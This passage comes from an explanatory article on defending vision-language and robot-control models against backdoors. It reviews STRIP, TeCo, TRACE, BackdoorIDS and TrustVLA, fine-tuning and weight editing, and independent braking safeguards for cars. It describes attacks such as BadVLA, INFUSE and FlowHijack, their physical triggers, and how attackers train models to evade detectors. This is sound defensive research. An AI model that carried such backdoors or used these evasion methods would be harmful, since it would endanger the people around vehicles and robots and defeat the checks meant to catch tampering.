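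In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on robot-control models in simulation. They used the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks, which made the robot fail every task when the trigger was present. It still failed every task after the images were compressed to JPEG quality 20 or had noise added. On the hardest set of tasks, the noise lowered success without the trigger from 94.0% to 85.0% for one model and from 92.6% to 85.0% for the other. On easier tasks, it lowered success by at most about two percentage points.

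Some newer methods add noise to the image and use an image generator to restore it. *BackdoorIDS* compares two such methods on a classifier with a white-square trigger. They lowered attack success from 99% to 16% and 11%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 79% to 62% and 64%. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and the model was LLaVA-1.5, attack success was still 82% and 44%.

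### Comparing answers to altered copies

Another option is to leave the input alone and test whether the model reacts strangely to altered copies of it. STRIP blends each input with several random clean images. If the model keeps giving the same answer, something in the input may be overriding everything else. The measure is the average entropy of the model's predictions, where $p_{jc}$ is the probability of class *c* for blended copy *j*:

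$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{jc}\log p_{jc}$$

STRIP blends an input with other pictures and treats low entropy, meaning confident answers, as suspicious. A bright square stays visible after blending, but Wenger and colleagues found that real objects fade into the other picture, so the answers vary as they would for a clean image. When they set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, STRIP did better than chance but still missed most of the triggered photographs.

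*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a method that applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, each at five strengths. For each kind, TeCo records the lowest strength that changes the model's answer, or 6 if none does. It then calculates the standard deviation of these numbers. The model's answer on a clean image tends to change at similar strengths across the different kinds of corruption, while a digital trigger may withstand noise but fail under light compression.

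These invented figures, for four of the corruptions, show how the method works and how an object might evade it:

| Input | Noise | Blur | JPEG | Fog | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Fragile digital trigger | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Sturdy real object | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |

If the object withstands almost every change to the image, its results will be as consistent as those of the clean image. This is plausible for the sunglasses and bandana, which kept working under heavy blur, compression and noise. Liu and colleagues tested only digital triggers, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

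On those triggers, TeCo's average AUROC was 0.94, so a randomly chosen triggered image had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one (guessing would give 50%). A deployed system needs a threshold, however, and with one fixed threshold for all attacks, TeCo sorted about 79% of images correctly. It can also require 75 extra runs of the model for each image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

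An attacker can train a model to evade the method. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues did this with a hidden pattern that differs from image to image. The method's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 93% to 90%. On two other datasets, AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

Object detectors need a different comparison because they report many objects in each picture. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TeCo's average AUROC on detectors was only 0.55–0.60. The paper's own method, TRACE, faintly blends different backgrounds into the picture. The detector's confidence in an ordinary object varies with the background, but its confidence in a trigger it mistakes for an object stays steady. To find triggers that hide objects from the detector, TRACE pastes an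 easily recognised object in many places and checks where the detector misses it.

TRACE averaged 0.82–0.91 across models and datasets. When the trigger was two natural objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella, it scored 0.75–0.85. This test was the closest to an ordinary street scene, and its results were among the weaker ones. On roads, detectors recognise the uniform shape and colour of stop signs so reliably that the signs can resemble triggers, and TRACE needs an extra step to filter them out. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues trained to evade TRACE lowered its AUROC to about 0.6 and still succeeded 58–73% of the time.

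### Covering the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* checks image encoders, including those used in VLMs. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and covers the squares one by one in random order. The encoder's output changes gradually if the image is clean, but if the image contains a trigger, the output stays almost constant until enough of the trigger is covered, then jumps. The detector groups the outputs by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one group.

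In its main tests, the detector caught 83–97% of triggered images but also flagged 17–28% of clean ones. On LLaVA-1.5, the rates were 97% and 24%. If a car checked one image a second, a 24% rate would mean more than 850 false alarms an hour. On one CLIP encoder, covering larger squares reduced false alarms from 26% to 7% and detections from 96% to 86%, but a 7% rate would still mean about 240 false alarms an hour. The check also took 3.2 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, which is too slow for braking decisions. The detector would suit a service that reviews uploaded pictures much better.

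All the triggers were digital patches or overlays. With a real balloon, even a clean encoder's output might change sharply when the balloon disappears, so the method could raise more false alarms. It would probably also miss a backdoor like BadVLMDriver's. Ni and colleagues left LLaVA's image encoder unchanged and trained only the parts after it, so the encoder's output would look normal.

TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues propose for robots, needs access to the model's internal activity and a small set of normal runs, but no examples of the trigger. At each step, it estimates how uncertain the model is about each part of the image. In the backdoored models, a trigger made this uncertainty abnormally uniform. TrustVLA combines several such signs into a score *R* and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit τ set from the normal runs.

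It then looks for the cause. Attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the image, suggests candidate regions. TrustVLA covers each region *S* in turn and accepts it as the likely trigger only if the score returns to normal:

$$R(M_S(X))\le\tau$$

$M_S(X)$ is the image *X* with that region covered. If a region passes, software paints over it with a plausible background and the robot continues. If no region passes, the system reports a fault so that the robot can stop.

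In simulations by Fu and colleagues, the trigger removed 100% of the robot's normal success without TrustVLA. With TrustVLA, it removed an average of 7.0% under the BadVLA attack and 2.2% under INFUSE. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each attack. The researchers also tested BadVLA on a real arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. The table shows successes in 30 runs.

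| Task | Clean model, no block | Backdoored, no block | Backdoored, block | Block and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

This is the best evidence so far that a defence can counter a real object in front of a working robot. The samples are small, so 15 successes in 30 runs has a confidence interval of 33% to 67%. Fu and colleagues also give no results for the real arm with TrustVLA on and no block present, so TrustVLA's false alarm rate on the real arm is unknown. That rate matters in a home, where new objects appear every day. In simulation, they pasted a harmless white or grey patch into the picture, and neither caused an alarm in 20 runs, but a pasted patch is a poor substitute for a real unfamiliar object.

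TrustVLA also depends on being able to find and remove the trigger. It searches for a region of at most 16 image tiles, about 6% of the picture, and an object close to a wrist-mounted camera could fill more than that. Fu and colleagues don't promise recovery in three cases: attackers who train against the defence, filters that change the whole image, and triggers inseparable from an object the robot needs. If the trigger is the mug that the robot has to pick up, painting over it hides the mug from the robot. In these cases, the defence is meant to detect the problem and stop.

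The last of these cases is already practical. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes robot backdoors triggered by an object's state or by an ordinary item in the background, with demonstrations in simulation and on a real robot arm. TrustVLA might be able to paint over a background item, but it can't paint over a state, such as a drawer being open, when the task involves the drawer.

To test TrustVLA against attackers who adapt to it, Fu and colleagues trained two backdoored models to imitate normal internal activity. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 50 runs with each model. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because Fu and colleagues designed the defence themselves and made only two attempts to evade it.

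### Training the backdoor away

A defender can train the model further on clean data without having to find the trigger. Ni and colleagues tried this on their driving model with the football trigger, using up to 3,000 ordinary pictures from a car's rear camera. Attack success generally fell as they added pictures, and with all 3,000 it was close to zero for both sudden braking and sudden acceleration.

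They consider this impractical because it takes about as much effort as adapting a clean VLM, and companies that rely on outside suppliers lack the resources for that. This seems too pessimistic, since 3,000 pictures is a modest number for a company that runs cars. A better reason for caution is that the football was one of their weaker triggers, and they didn't report the same test with the balloon or the cone. They also knew the trigger, so they could check that it had stopped working. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger sees the same normal behaviour before and after cleaning.

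Later attacks, such as INFUSE, were built to survive further training on clean data. Fu and colleagues tested a model backdoored with INFUSE on two sets of simulated tasks after this training. It completed about 98% of tasks without the trigger and none of 500 with it.

Editing the weights directly has had mixed results. Fu and colleagues compared the backdoored models with the original clean model and reset the 20% of components that had changed most. This barely affected BadVLA. For INFUSE, the trigger still removed 60% of normal success on average, ranging from 21% to 99% depending on the tasks. Another method, which prunes suspicious neurons, left one model unable to complete any of 500 normal tasks. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model is unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean.

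### Safeguards outside the model

Reese and colleagues recommend combining several protections, starting with careful data sourcing and checks on where a model came from. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the model after the supplier released it, but not that the supplier's training data was clean. To check that, the buyer needs a record of who contributed each batch of data. If one batch looks suspicious, the supplier can retrain without it, which also produces the clean model needed for comparison in a proper test.

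In a vehicle, the most useful safeguard is an emergency brake that doesn't rely on the suspect model. It should have its own sensor, such as radar, because a second program that uses the same camera and encoder could fail at the same moment. It also has to act early. In the earlier example of a car accelerating towards a pedestrian, taking over after one second was too late, and with the same braking force the brake would have to take over within about 0.7 seconds.

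The designers could instead limit the model's commands. If the brake still took a full second to respond, the car would stop in time only if its acceleration stayed below about 0.6 m/s². A simple rule could enforce that limit whenever the independent sensor detects something ahead. A similar rule could allow hard braking only when that sensor confirms an obstacle, but it would also block hard braking when the model correctly detects a danger that the sensor has missed.

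The planner should also have a deadline after which it ignores the VLM and follows a cautious default, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. The deadline protects against triggers that lengthen the VLM's answer and against slow defences. TrustVLA's timings in simulation suggest that each search for a trigger region takes roughly 0.4 seconds, during which the car would travel more than 5 metres. A robot arm can usually pause for that long, but a moving car can't, so its default needs to be safe without the model's answer.
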